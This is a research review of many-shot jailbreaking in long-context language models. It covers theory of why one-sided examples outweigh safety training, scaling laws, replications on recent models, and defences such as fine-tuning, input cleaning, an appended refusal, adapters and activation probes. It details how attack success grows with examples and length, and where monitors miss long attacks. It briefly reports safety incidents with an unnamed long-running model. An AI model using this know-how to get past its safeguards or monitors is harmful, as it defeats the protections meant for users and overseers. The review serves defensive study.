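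Other text in the window can work against an attacker. The theorem's extensions show that the bad text has to grow in proportion to any preceding instructions to behave well. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies also count as evidence for the good component, and by the paper's estimates the attacker needs two or three sentences of bad text to offset each sentence of reply. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the bad text the attacker needs, or 69 in the worked example if *n* is 1,000. Neutral text, which both components are equally likely to produce, adds no evidence, so on this theory a long window is dangerous only because it can hold more one-sided evidence.

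### Do real models update like this?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the Bayesian picture on three small open models. They gave each model up to 128 examples in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions as a psychopath or a narcissist might, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit the same character. They fitted the results with a rule in which the logarithm of the odds starts at a fixed value and rises with *N*^(1 − η), where *N* is the number of examples and η is between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with measurements kept out of the fit. The rule also predicted how many examples it would take for the new character to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

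Because η is above zero, each new example adds less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that their argument still holds with this slowdown, but the inputs must be much longer. If η is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of length, and the 198 sentences in the worked example become as many as 39,000, which would nearly fill a million-token window. The 336 sentences become about 113,000, which would not fit. Reducing α by a factor of a million then means the attacker must add about 74,000 sentences instead of 138. How much protection a shorter window or better safety training could offer therefore depends heavily on η, which researchers have so far estimated only for small models and simple questions.

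*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) used a similar law to study what safety training changes. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The tuned model started with a lower weight on harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. The mixture theory predicts this if training lowers α and leaves the bad component intact.

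The law itself is less certain. On very small models that Arora and colleagues trained, it predicted a whole curve from its first 5% better than the other formulas tested. On seven released models with up to 405 billion parameters, it fitted about as well as several formulas with no Bayesian basis, including the power law from the many-shot jailbreaking experiments. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian reading is compatible with how models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

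### Examples as a temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. It usually relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted answer more likely. According to the second explanation, examples in the input have much the same effect on the next reply, although the weights stay fixed and the effect disappears when the examples leave the window. A longer window can hold more examples, which would act like a larger training set.

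The idea came from small experiments, which *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts. Researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to fit straight lines to data points in their input. The networks' answers closely matched those of gradient descent. Theorists showed that the best possible settings for a simplified transformer make each layer carry out one step of gradient descent.

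Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to jailbreaks in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful question-and-answer pairs before a fixed harmful question, recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, and plotted it on a map made from ordinary harmful and harmless requests. In both of the small open models they studied, the question's point started among the harmful requests, which the model refuses, and moved step by step as examples were added until, with 16, it lay among the harmless ones.

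This drift shows that the examples have a cumulative effect, but a Bayesian learner's activity could drift in the same way. Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that the examples are equivalent to fine-tuning on the same harmful material. Their argument is a first-order approximation, valid only if the implied changes to the weights are small. It also averages the examples' effects instead of adding them, so on its own it doesn't explain why 16 similar examples should move the model further than one.

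A more direct test is to fine-tune a model on some examples and compare it with the original model given the same examples in its input. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, did this with a small model and six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. With 16 examples in its input, the original model was right 89% of the time. Fine-tuned copies were right 87% to 88% of the time and gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of questions. Two models that accurate would agree on about 78% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

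Other results from the same study count against the theory. Under one version of it, the examples should be equivalent to a particular change in the model's weights. Skianis and Likas calculated that change and applied it to the model. Accuracy was only 13%, though they describe this as the result for their own implementation. When they reworded the questions, the prompted model still got 89% right, while a model with one fine-tuned layer fell to 48%.

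Earlier work had already raised doubts about whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, score about as well as trained ones on the similarity measures others had used as evidence. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) reports that in LLaMA-7B, the order of the examples affects the two processes differently, and that they change the model's output in different ways. The paper calls their equivalence an "open hypothesis".

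There may be no single mechanism. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes research that traces much of in-context learning to a few attention heads, which are small parts of the network that pass on a compact representation of the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) finds that more examples reliably help on tasks that need no reasoning, but have unstable effects on reasoning tasks unless the model was trained to reason.

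The two explanations are compatible, since the Bayesian one describes what a model computes and the fine-tuning one describes how it does so. The Bayesian explanation has better evidence on this question, because it predicts how behaviour changes with the number of examples. The fine-tuning explanation has been more useful as a source of ideas for defences.

### How far the theorem reaches

Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires α to be above zero, which is plausible for current models. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common safety training makes harmful outputs less likely without deleting them. Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling supports this, since it drew harmful answers from models that had refused at first. But this is a fact about present training methods. In Arora and colleagues' very small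 models, enough further training did suppress the unwanted behaviour, though larger models needed more training.

The mixture assumption is more demanding. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires a bad part that stays bad after every possible input and keeps the same weight α in texts of every length. A model that refused more often than not after any amount of bad text would have no such part. The mathematics doesn't rule out such a model, so experiments would have to show whether developers can train one.

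Proving that an input exists also doesn't give an attacker a way to find it, because the attacker can't sample from the bad component of someone else's model. Wolf and colleagues' experiment weakens this objection, since a fine-tuned copy worked well enough as a substitute, and anyone can fine-tune an open model. However, they tested opinions and personality traits, which are much easier to bring out than detailed help with a weapon. Their scores also cover only the next sentence, so a model that wrote one bad sentence and then stopped would count as a success for the attacker.

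Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, avoid that last weakness by treating the model's whole answer as the unit. They split a request into a concept, such as a bomb, and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, and they too conclude that no amount of it rules out jailbreaks. Their argument doesn't depend on the length of the input.

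Wolf and colleagues suggest that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory", since a better-trained model takes a longer input to corrupt. But their formula gives a length at which a successful attack is certain to exist, and shorter attacks may exist too, such as the meaningless 20-token endings described in the previous section. A regulator therefore can't use the theorem to determine what length is safe.

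Finally, the theorem describes a model on its own, while people usually reach a commercial model through filters. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about defences that rewrite inputs before the model receives them. If such a defence leaves safe inputs alone and always treats similar inputs similarly, it must let at least one borderline input through unchanged. The proof doesn't cover filters that block suspicious inputs, because they make a sharp cut between similar ones. Dutt and colleagues tested several filters on current models and found that the rate of harmful answers fell as the filters did more work, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm mainly by keywords, and false matches alone could keep the measured rate above zero.

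## What did the many-shot jailbreaking experiments find?

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker writes one long input containing a very large number of examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. Wolf and colleagues' theorem predicts that enough one-sided text will outweigh safety training, so the method directly tests whether longer inputs give attackers more influence over real models.

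Earlier researchers had tried jailbreaking models with a handful of examples, about as many as a short context window could hold. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tried hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023.

### From five examples to 256

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of bad behaviour: helping with malicious acts such as making weapons or spreading disinformation, answering yes-or-no questions in a way that reveals traits such as psychopathy, and insulting a user who has asked something harmless.

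The researchers used a classifier to count how often the model went along with the examples instead of refusing. They also chose a bad answer in advance and recorded its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A lower value means the answer is more likely. This measure can reveal a growing risk while bad answers are still too rare to turn up in ordinary testing.

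With five examples, the method had no effect on Claude 2.0. With 256, it worked consistently on all the tasks, though not on every attempt. On requests involving deception, for instance, 61% of attempts succeeded with 205 examples. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely. The longest inputs, used for the malicious requests, were nearly 70,000 tokens long, and the success rate was still rising at that length.

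The experiments also used the personality questions to compare five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and the small open model Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough for all of them. Even Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens could hold that many, because each example is a brief question with a one-word answer. Examples of malicious help are much longer, at roughly 270 tokens each if the 70,000-token inputs held about 256 of them. Llama 2's window would hold 15 examples of that size, and a million-token window about 3,700.

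A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code, using HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than the other methods tested, sometimes by a wide margin. Combining it with other known techniques can reduce the number of examples needed.

### A law for the number of examples

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood falls in a regular way as examples are added. With *n* examples in the input,

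−E[log P] = C*n*^(−*a*) + K

P is the probability the model gives the chosen bad answer. E is the average over many requests and selections of examples, so the left side is the expected negative log-likelihood. C is the intercept, which sets how unlikely the bad answer is at the start. The exponent *a* sets how fast the left side falls as *n* grows, and K is the floor it approaches. With enough examples, the bad answer becomes nearly certain if K is 0, but if K is 1, the corresponding probability never exceeds e^(−1), or about 37%.

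Take C = 10, *a* = 0.5 and K = 0. These values are an illustration and do not describe any particular model.

| Examples (*n*) | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 73% |

Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood of a bad answer, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The probability of a bad answer starts out negligible and then becomes large. A tester who ran 1,000 trials with one example in each would have a 96% chance of seeing no bad answers. However, a developer who can read the log-likelihoods could fit the line to short inputs and estimate how likely a bad answer is with longer ones.

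The law also implies that a modest cut in length would achieve little. Going from 256 examples to 128 lowers the probability only from 54% to 41%. Keeping it below 1% would require limiting the input to at most four examples.

The law concerns an average of logarithms, so it can't be read directly as a success rate. Suppose a model gives the bad answer to one request with a probability of 90% and to another with a probability of 0.005%. The average success rate is 45%. But the two negative log-likelihoods are about 0.1 and 9.9, which average 5, and e^(−5) is 0.7%. When the probabilities vary widely between requests, converting the average logarithm into a success rate makes an attack look much weaker than it is.

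Each measurement also covers only one specific wording of the answer. In the insult test, the average negative log-likelihoods were above 100, so a typical reference answer had a probability below 10^(−43), but the model could still insult the user in many other words. This problem largely disappears with yes-or-no questions, because the bad answer is a single word.

### Harmless tasks follow the same law

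Anil and colleagues also gave models examples from six question sets unrelated to safety, covering trivia, logic, common sense and fact-checking. As the number of examples grew, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer fell along a power law, as it had for harmful answers. Other researchers had already found a similar curve for ordinary text, where a model predicts the next token better the more text comes before it.

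This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as in-context learning. Anil and colleagues tested whether a transformer could produce such a power law by analysing a simplified model of induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. They found two mechanisms that would each produce a power law, but left it to later work to test whether real models use them.

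If the mechanism is shared, it will be hard to remove, because learning from examples is much of what makes a long window useful. A change that stopped a model from learning bad behaviour this way might also stop it from learning Kalamang from a grammar manual.

The similar curves are only indirect evidence, though, since many unrelated processes follow power laws. Arora and colleagues also found that other formulas fit released models about as well. All four that they tried had average errors of 16% to 17% of the mean probability. The power law's error ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 29% for Google's small Gemma 2B. Formulas that agree over a few hundred examples can disagree over the thousands that fit in a million-token window, so forecasts at that length are uncertain.

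### Larger models learned faster

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of bad behaviour. On many tasks their exponent was higher, which means they learned faster from the examples.

Small differences in the exponent greatly change how many examples the attack needs. In the worked example, the bad answer reaches a probability of 50% after about 210 examples with an exponent of 0.5, about 790 with 0.4, and about 86 with 0.6. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because it suggests that the attack will get stronger as models grow, unless developers find a way to stop it without harming the models' other abilities.

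By contrast, changing the layout of the examples shifted the intercept but hardly changed the exponent. Training, which the next section covers, also mainly changed the intercept in these experiments.

### What the first study left open

All the models in the study date from 2023, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Anil and colleagues told many other developers about the method, which gave those developers a chance to prepare defences.

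The basic form of the attack required API access, because chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude's own app did not let users insert invented earlier turns. The results therefore apply more directly to people who build software on a model than to people who use a chat app.

The researchers also chose the tests themselves. Answering a question as a psychopath would is bad behaviour, but it gives no one the means to do harm. The classifier for malicious requests detected refusals, but a model that doesn't refuse may still give useless instructions. The researchers could not include Google's models in the log-likelihood comparison because Google did not provide the necessary probabilities.

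### Later tests on other models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used up to 48 examples and averaged over 100 requests from each data set. After four examples from one set, 94% of the model's replies were still appropriate, but after 48 it was highly susceptible to the attack. Panickssery had also worked on the original study, so this replication was not fully independent.

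Other researchers have found the plain method much less effective on newer commercial models. Chen and colleagues put 32 harmful examples before requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 10.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, the rates were 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3.

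These figures are more reliable as rough levels than as evidence of how the success rate changes with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues give two different rates for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples. Their main results give 39.5%, but their account of longer inputs gives 22%, and 39.5% only with 256 examples. The rate for Llama peaked at 64 examples instead of rising throughout.

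Many-shot jailbreaking was also no longer the strongest attack. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that build up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. On GPT-4o, these succeeded between 46% and 100% of the time, depending on the method and the set of requests. A developer who had defended against many-shot jailbreaking would still have needed to defend against these much shorter attacks.

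The most recent models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested these two and five smaller open models with up to 12 examples made of text, images or both. The table shows success rates with text examples for four of the seven models.

| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
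|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 29% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19% | 38% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21% | 41% | 49% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37% | 52% | 64% | 72% |

This attack is stronger than the original because Zhang and colleagues also altered the examples to make them more effective. With eight text examples, larger alterations raised GPT-5.4's compliance rate from 35% to 52%. The alterations probably explain much of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results, in which an older OpenAI model complied only 10% of the time after 32 examples. The two studies also used different requests, so their percentages don't show whether OpenAI's models became more or less resistant.

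In Zhang and colleagues' study, the success rate rose for all seven models with every increase in the number of examples. For GPT-5.4, about half of the rise came from the first four text examples, which fits the earlier finding that each new example adds less evidence than the one before. Spreading the same examples over several turns produced a similar rise in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, though the success rates were slightly lower.

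The results on model size are mixed. The largest Qwen model was safer than the smallest at every number of examples, but the attack's success rate against it rose by 39 percentage points over the 12 examples, compared with 35 for the smallest. Larger models may learn more from examples and still be safer overall if the attack's success rate against them starts lower, at least when there are few examples.

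### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples also makes an input longer, so a rising jailbreak success rate doesn't show whether the examples or the length caused the rise. If the harmful examples caused it, a context limit helps only by reducing how many of them fit, but if length itself weakens refusals, ordinary long inputs are a risk too.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, argue that input length is the main factor in whether these attacks succeed. They tested Llama and Qwen models on 50 clearly harmful requests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled the window with 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short examples. Success depended mainly on the total length and rose sharply near the maximum.

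The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with other material. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well, and often better on the Llama models. On those models, repeating one example hundreds of times or filling the window with meaningless text also worked. If the models were simply learning to imitate harmful answers, none of these substitutes should have been as effective.

However, most of these tests began with an instruction that weakens refusals, so the main results show how length affects a model that an attacker has already influenced in another way. In these tests, attack success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again only near the end of the context window. With a safe instruction, the models generally resisted until the input approached its maximum length.

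There is good evidence that the content of the examples matters when length stays about the same. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of examples at eight and varied how many were harmful. With text examples, GPT-5.4 complied 12% of the time when two of the eight were harmful, 29% when four were, and 36% when all were. The 12% rate is close to the 11% seen with no examples, so six harmless examples roughly cancelled out two harmful ones. The Bayesian explanation predicts this, because harmless examples count as evidence for good behaviour.

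Anil and colleagues had already found that examples of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but that examples from a wide range of other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. Zhang and colleagues also found that variety helped. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from it, and suggest that the difference may come from their use of existing public data sets, since models may respond less to harmful material that was already in their training data.

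*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a more direct test of length. In its experiments, users request something innocent, such as a piece of writing, but supply harmful material for it. The researchers lengthened this material while keeping its meaning almost the same. For most of the models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma, the rate of harmful responses fell slightly, because the models became confused and asked the user to stop repeating the text. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose considerably as the input approached the maximum length.

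Kim and colleagues also found some of their clearest effects in Llama models near the end of the context window. Part of the explanation may be that models generally work badly there, and a model that processes its input less reliably may also follow its safety training less reliably. Arora and colleagues excluded the last tenth of each model's window from their analysis because many models got worse at their tasks there.

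Training could also explain why harmless text worked so well. Kim and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning. Consistent with the original study, harmful examples made the model more likely to comply, and harmless ones did not. The tuned version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, and that training may not have carried over to other kinds of long input.

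On balance, harmful examples weaken refusals in a wide range of models, including recent commercial ones, apart from any effect of length. The evidence that length alone weakens refusals is narrower, coming mostly from open models, and is strongest in the Llama family near the maximum input length. A developer could reduce the risk from length by offering a somewhat shorter window than the model supports, but this would hardly affect an attack that works with 12 examples.

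### What developers report about current models

Developers now describe resistance to jailbreaks in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI reports, in both its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra and the model's system card, that the model is much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". A trajectory is the whole sequence of a model's steps in a conversation or task, so the claim covers more than long runs of examples. It only compares the model with an earlier one, and does not mean that long attacks have stopped working.

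Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1. The same document reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as the earlier Mythos 5. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests on Anthropic's chat site.

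Both companies have since released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Outside researchers measured the effect of adding examples in even older commercial models, and Zhang and colleagues stopped at 12 examples, a tiny fraction of what those models' context windows can hold.

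## Can training or filtering remove the effect of length?

Developers can train a model to resist many-shot jailbreaking, add protective text to its input, or screen its inputs and replies with classifiers. A low success rate in testing doesn't show that a defence works at every length, because the attack might have succeeded with more examples than the testers used. A better measure is how the defence changes the power law. If it raises only the intercept, C, the attacker needs more examples before the attack works, but if it brings the exponent, *a*, close to zero, extra examples become nearly useless.

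### Delaying the attack or stopping it

In the worked example, with C at 10 and the exponent *a* at 0.5, the bad answer reaches a probability of 54% after 256 examples. Doubling C to 20 quadruples the number of examples needed, to 1,024. Halving *a* to 0.25 instead squares the original 256, to 65,536. The last column below assumes 270 tokens per example, about the length of the examples of malicious help in the original study.

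| C | *a* | Examples needed for 54% | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 256 | 70,000 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1,024 | 280,000 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 4,096 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 0.25 | 65,536 | 18 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^14 |

Short tests exaggerate the benefit of a higher intercept. When C doubles, the probability of a bad answer after one example falls by a factor of about 22,000, but the attacker needs only four times as many examples to have a 54% chance of getting one.

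Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited window. But combining this jailbreak with others can lower the intercept again. In the example, a technique that halved C would cancel the gain from doubling it. Anil and colleagues conclude that a lasting defence has to lower the exponent or raise the floor, K.

### Training the model to resist

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during ordinary safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a higher reward for answers that a scoring model rates higher. Both methods raised the intercept for insults without lowering the exponent, and reinforcement learning did the same for deception.

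They then trained the model on the attack itself, pairing many-shot inputs of up to ten examples with harmless replies, and tested it with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, but the exponent hardly changed. After enough of this training, examples of good behaviour in the input no longer made good answers more likely, because the model had already learned to give them. Examples of bad behaviour still shifted its answers at about the same rate as before.

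Reinforcement learning on many-shot inputs gave similar results in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. The training inputs had at most ten examples, so these experiments don't show whether training on longer inputs would have lowered the exponent. The researchers also left open whether a different kind of training might do better.

Ackerman and Panickssery lowered the exponent in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined fine-tuning with input cleaning, in which the company running the model strips the user's text of the special markers that separate one speaker's words from another's. Without the markers, an invented conversation resembles quoted text more than the model's own earlier replies. The fine-tuning used about 4,000 examples, including attacks in both their original and cleaned forms, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles meant to preserve in-context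 learning.

The table shows how often two judge models rated replies appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 48 examples (28 for the third set of questions). A range means the judges disagreed.

| Test set | No defence | Cleaning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
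| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Cleaning may look more effective here than it would on a leading model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model resisted some cleaned attacks only because cleaning had changed their format and the model couldn't follow it.

After fine-tuning, extra examples no longer made the bad answer more likely on three of the four test sets, where the slope was flat or slightly reversed. On the first set of harmful questions, extra examples still had an effect, but the slope was shallower. The researchers estimate that attacks from that set would begin to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they could test, but about 3% of a million-token window.

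Ackerman and Panickssery credit the cleaned attacks in their training data for lowering the exponent, which Anthropic's training had not done. The length of the training attacks could also explain the difference. Theirs had up to 49 examples of harmful answers or 65 of insults, and their tests had no more than 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times the length they had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery's result therefore shows that training can flatten the curve in one small model over the lengths it covers, but not that the curve stays flat at greater lengths.

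Fine-tuning reduced the model's usefulness only slightly. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from up to 64 examples just as well. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. In long, friendly conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's, apparently because of their style.

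A variant that also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the attacks flattened the curves even more. Ackerman and Panickssery hoped the model would learn to tell these replies from its own, but they dropped the variant as too dangerous because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour itself.

Other training methods reduce success rates less and have worse side effects. Chen and colleagues tested two methods that fine-tune a model on attacks spread over several turns. With 32 harmful examples in the input, the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.5% to 28% with one method and 25% with the other. The more effective method also made the model refuse 28% of harmless questions that sound harmful, up from 9%.

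### Adding protective text to the input

A provider can also defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to the user's input. Anil and colleagues tested this on requests involving deception, using attacks with 205 examples. Placing examples of refusals before the input lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern. They did not measure how the warnings affected performance on harmless tasks. They reported these results as success rates, which don't show whether the exponent changed.

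The position of the added text seems to matter more than the amount. Chen and colleagues added one fixed exchange to the input, in which a user asks how to get past a security check and the assistant declines. They reasoned that if harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning, a refusal should counteract them. With 32 harmful examples, the attack on Llama succeeded 58% of the time when the refusal came at the start of the input, 42.5% when it came in the middle, and 4.2% when it came at the end. With ten refusals inserted by an older method, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time.

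With the refusal at the end, the success rate fell to between 3.5% and 4.5% on all four main models, although GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had started at only about 10%. It stayed low as the attack grew from 32 to 256 examples, at no more than 4.2% for Llama and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3. A flat success rate is consistent with the defence having removed the effect of extra examples, but Chen and colleagues did not fit the power law, and the underlying probabilities could still be changing slowly while the success rate stays near 4%.

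Their explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that a single refusal can outweigh hundreds of harmful examples because safety training makes the model unusually responsive to refusals, but they don't measure this directly. The model may instead give more weight to the most recent text.

The defence has small drawbacks. It adds about 0.05 seconds to each request, and Llama's average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Refusals of harmless questions rose by less than half a percentage point on Llama and by up to 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

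Text at the start of the window can lose its effect as the input grows. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave the small open model Qwen3.5-4B safety instructions in its system prompt, then put varying amounts of text from old books between those instructions and a jailbreak. The instructions worked well when there was little text in between, but less well as the amount grew, and eventually the model resisted the jailbreak less often than it did with no instructions. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that the model's attention to its instructions weakens with distance.

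They compared this with defences that act on every token. One is a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights. They trained it on about 18,000 machine-written stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. To isolate the effect of the values, they then subtracted a second adapter trained on similar material without the ethical content. The training material contained no jailbreaks, but the defence held at every distance they tried.

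These adapters have larger drawbacks than an added refusal. At normal strength, they raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and reduced its ability to write code and use tools, though not its general knowledge or mathematics. A provider can adjust their strength while the model is running, for example when a conversation looks suspicious. Lowet and Kurzeja found smaller and less consistent benefits in models from three other families, none larger than eight billion parameters. They padded a single jailbreak with harmless text instead of adding harmful examples, so the results don't give an exponent for many-shot attacks.

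### Classifiers that read the whole input

A classifier leaves the model's exponent unchanged but can still limit the attack. Suppose it catches 97% of attacks of every length, and its mistakes are independent of how likely the model is to comply. An attack is then 3% as likely to succeed as before. In the power law, this adds about 3.5 to the floor K, so the probability of success cannot exceed 3% however many examples the attacker adds. This limit holds only if the classifier misses no larger a share of attacks in long inputs than in short ones.

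In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at nearly the full length of a million-token window. They used activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes the input. A probe needs far less computation than a second language model reading everything, because the first model has already done most of it. The long attacks were requests for help with cyberattacks, surrounded by harmless code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

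| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
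| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The averaging probe fails because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over a million tokens. A probe that reacts to the highest score anywhere in the input avoids this, but a million harmless tokens give it a million chances to raise a false alarm. The rolling-window probe compromises by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest of those averages. It did nearly as well as a probe trained on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much to train as one trained on short inputs.

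A many-shot attack contains harmful text from beginning to end, so averaging should hide it less, but Kramár and colleagues did not test one. Their results show that a monitor's performance on short inputs is a poor guide to its performance on long ones, even when the monitor is a language model.

Long records of AI agents at work pose a similar problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and gives a new score at every token. The researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a calibration set. In test records of up to 221,000 tokens, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text.

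The probes and the language models used as classifiers both became less accurate as more text came before a passage. Length may not be the whole reason, since the later passages also differed in content, and only 29 records had a passage with 128,000 or more tokens before it. In a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, the probe falsely flagged only 0.56%.

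### What developers have put into use

Google DeepMind used Kramár and colleagues' findings when it added probes for cyber misuse to public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model that reads only the uncertain cases. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

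Anthropic's system also works in two stages, but it reads the model's reply as well as the user's input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the company's earlier classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately, and that a classifier could recognise some attacks only by reading both together. In the newer design, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, which judges the reply in the context of the whole conversation.

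The researchers ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged one query in 2,000 for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that a single large classifier would use to read every exchange. Its rules covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not stop a many-shot attack meant to produce insults or disinformation.

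OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after safety incidents. It rebuilt its safeguards with several layers of defence and began monitoring whole trajectories. It also built tests from the failures it had seen, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

### Attackers who can adapt

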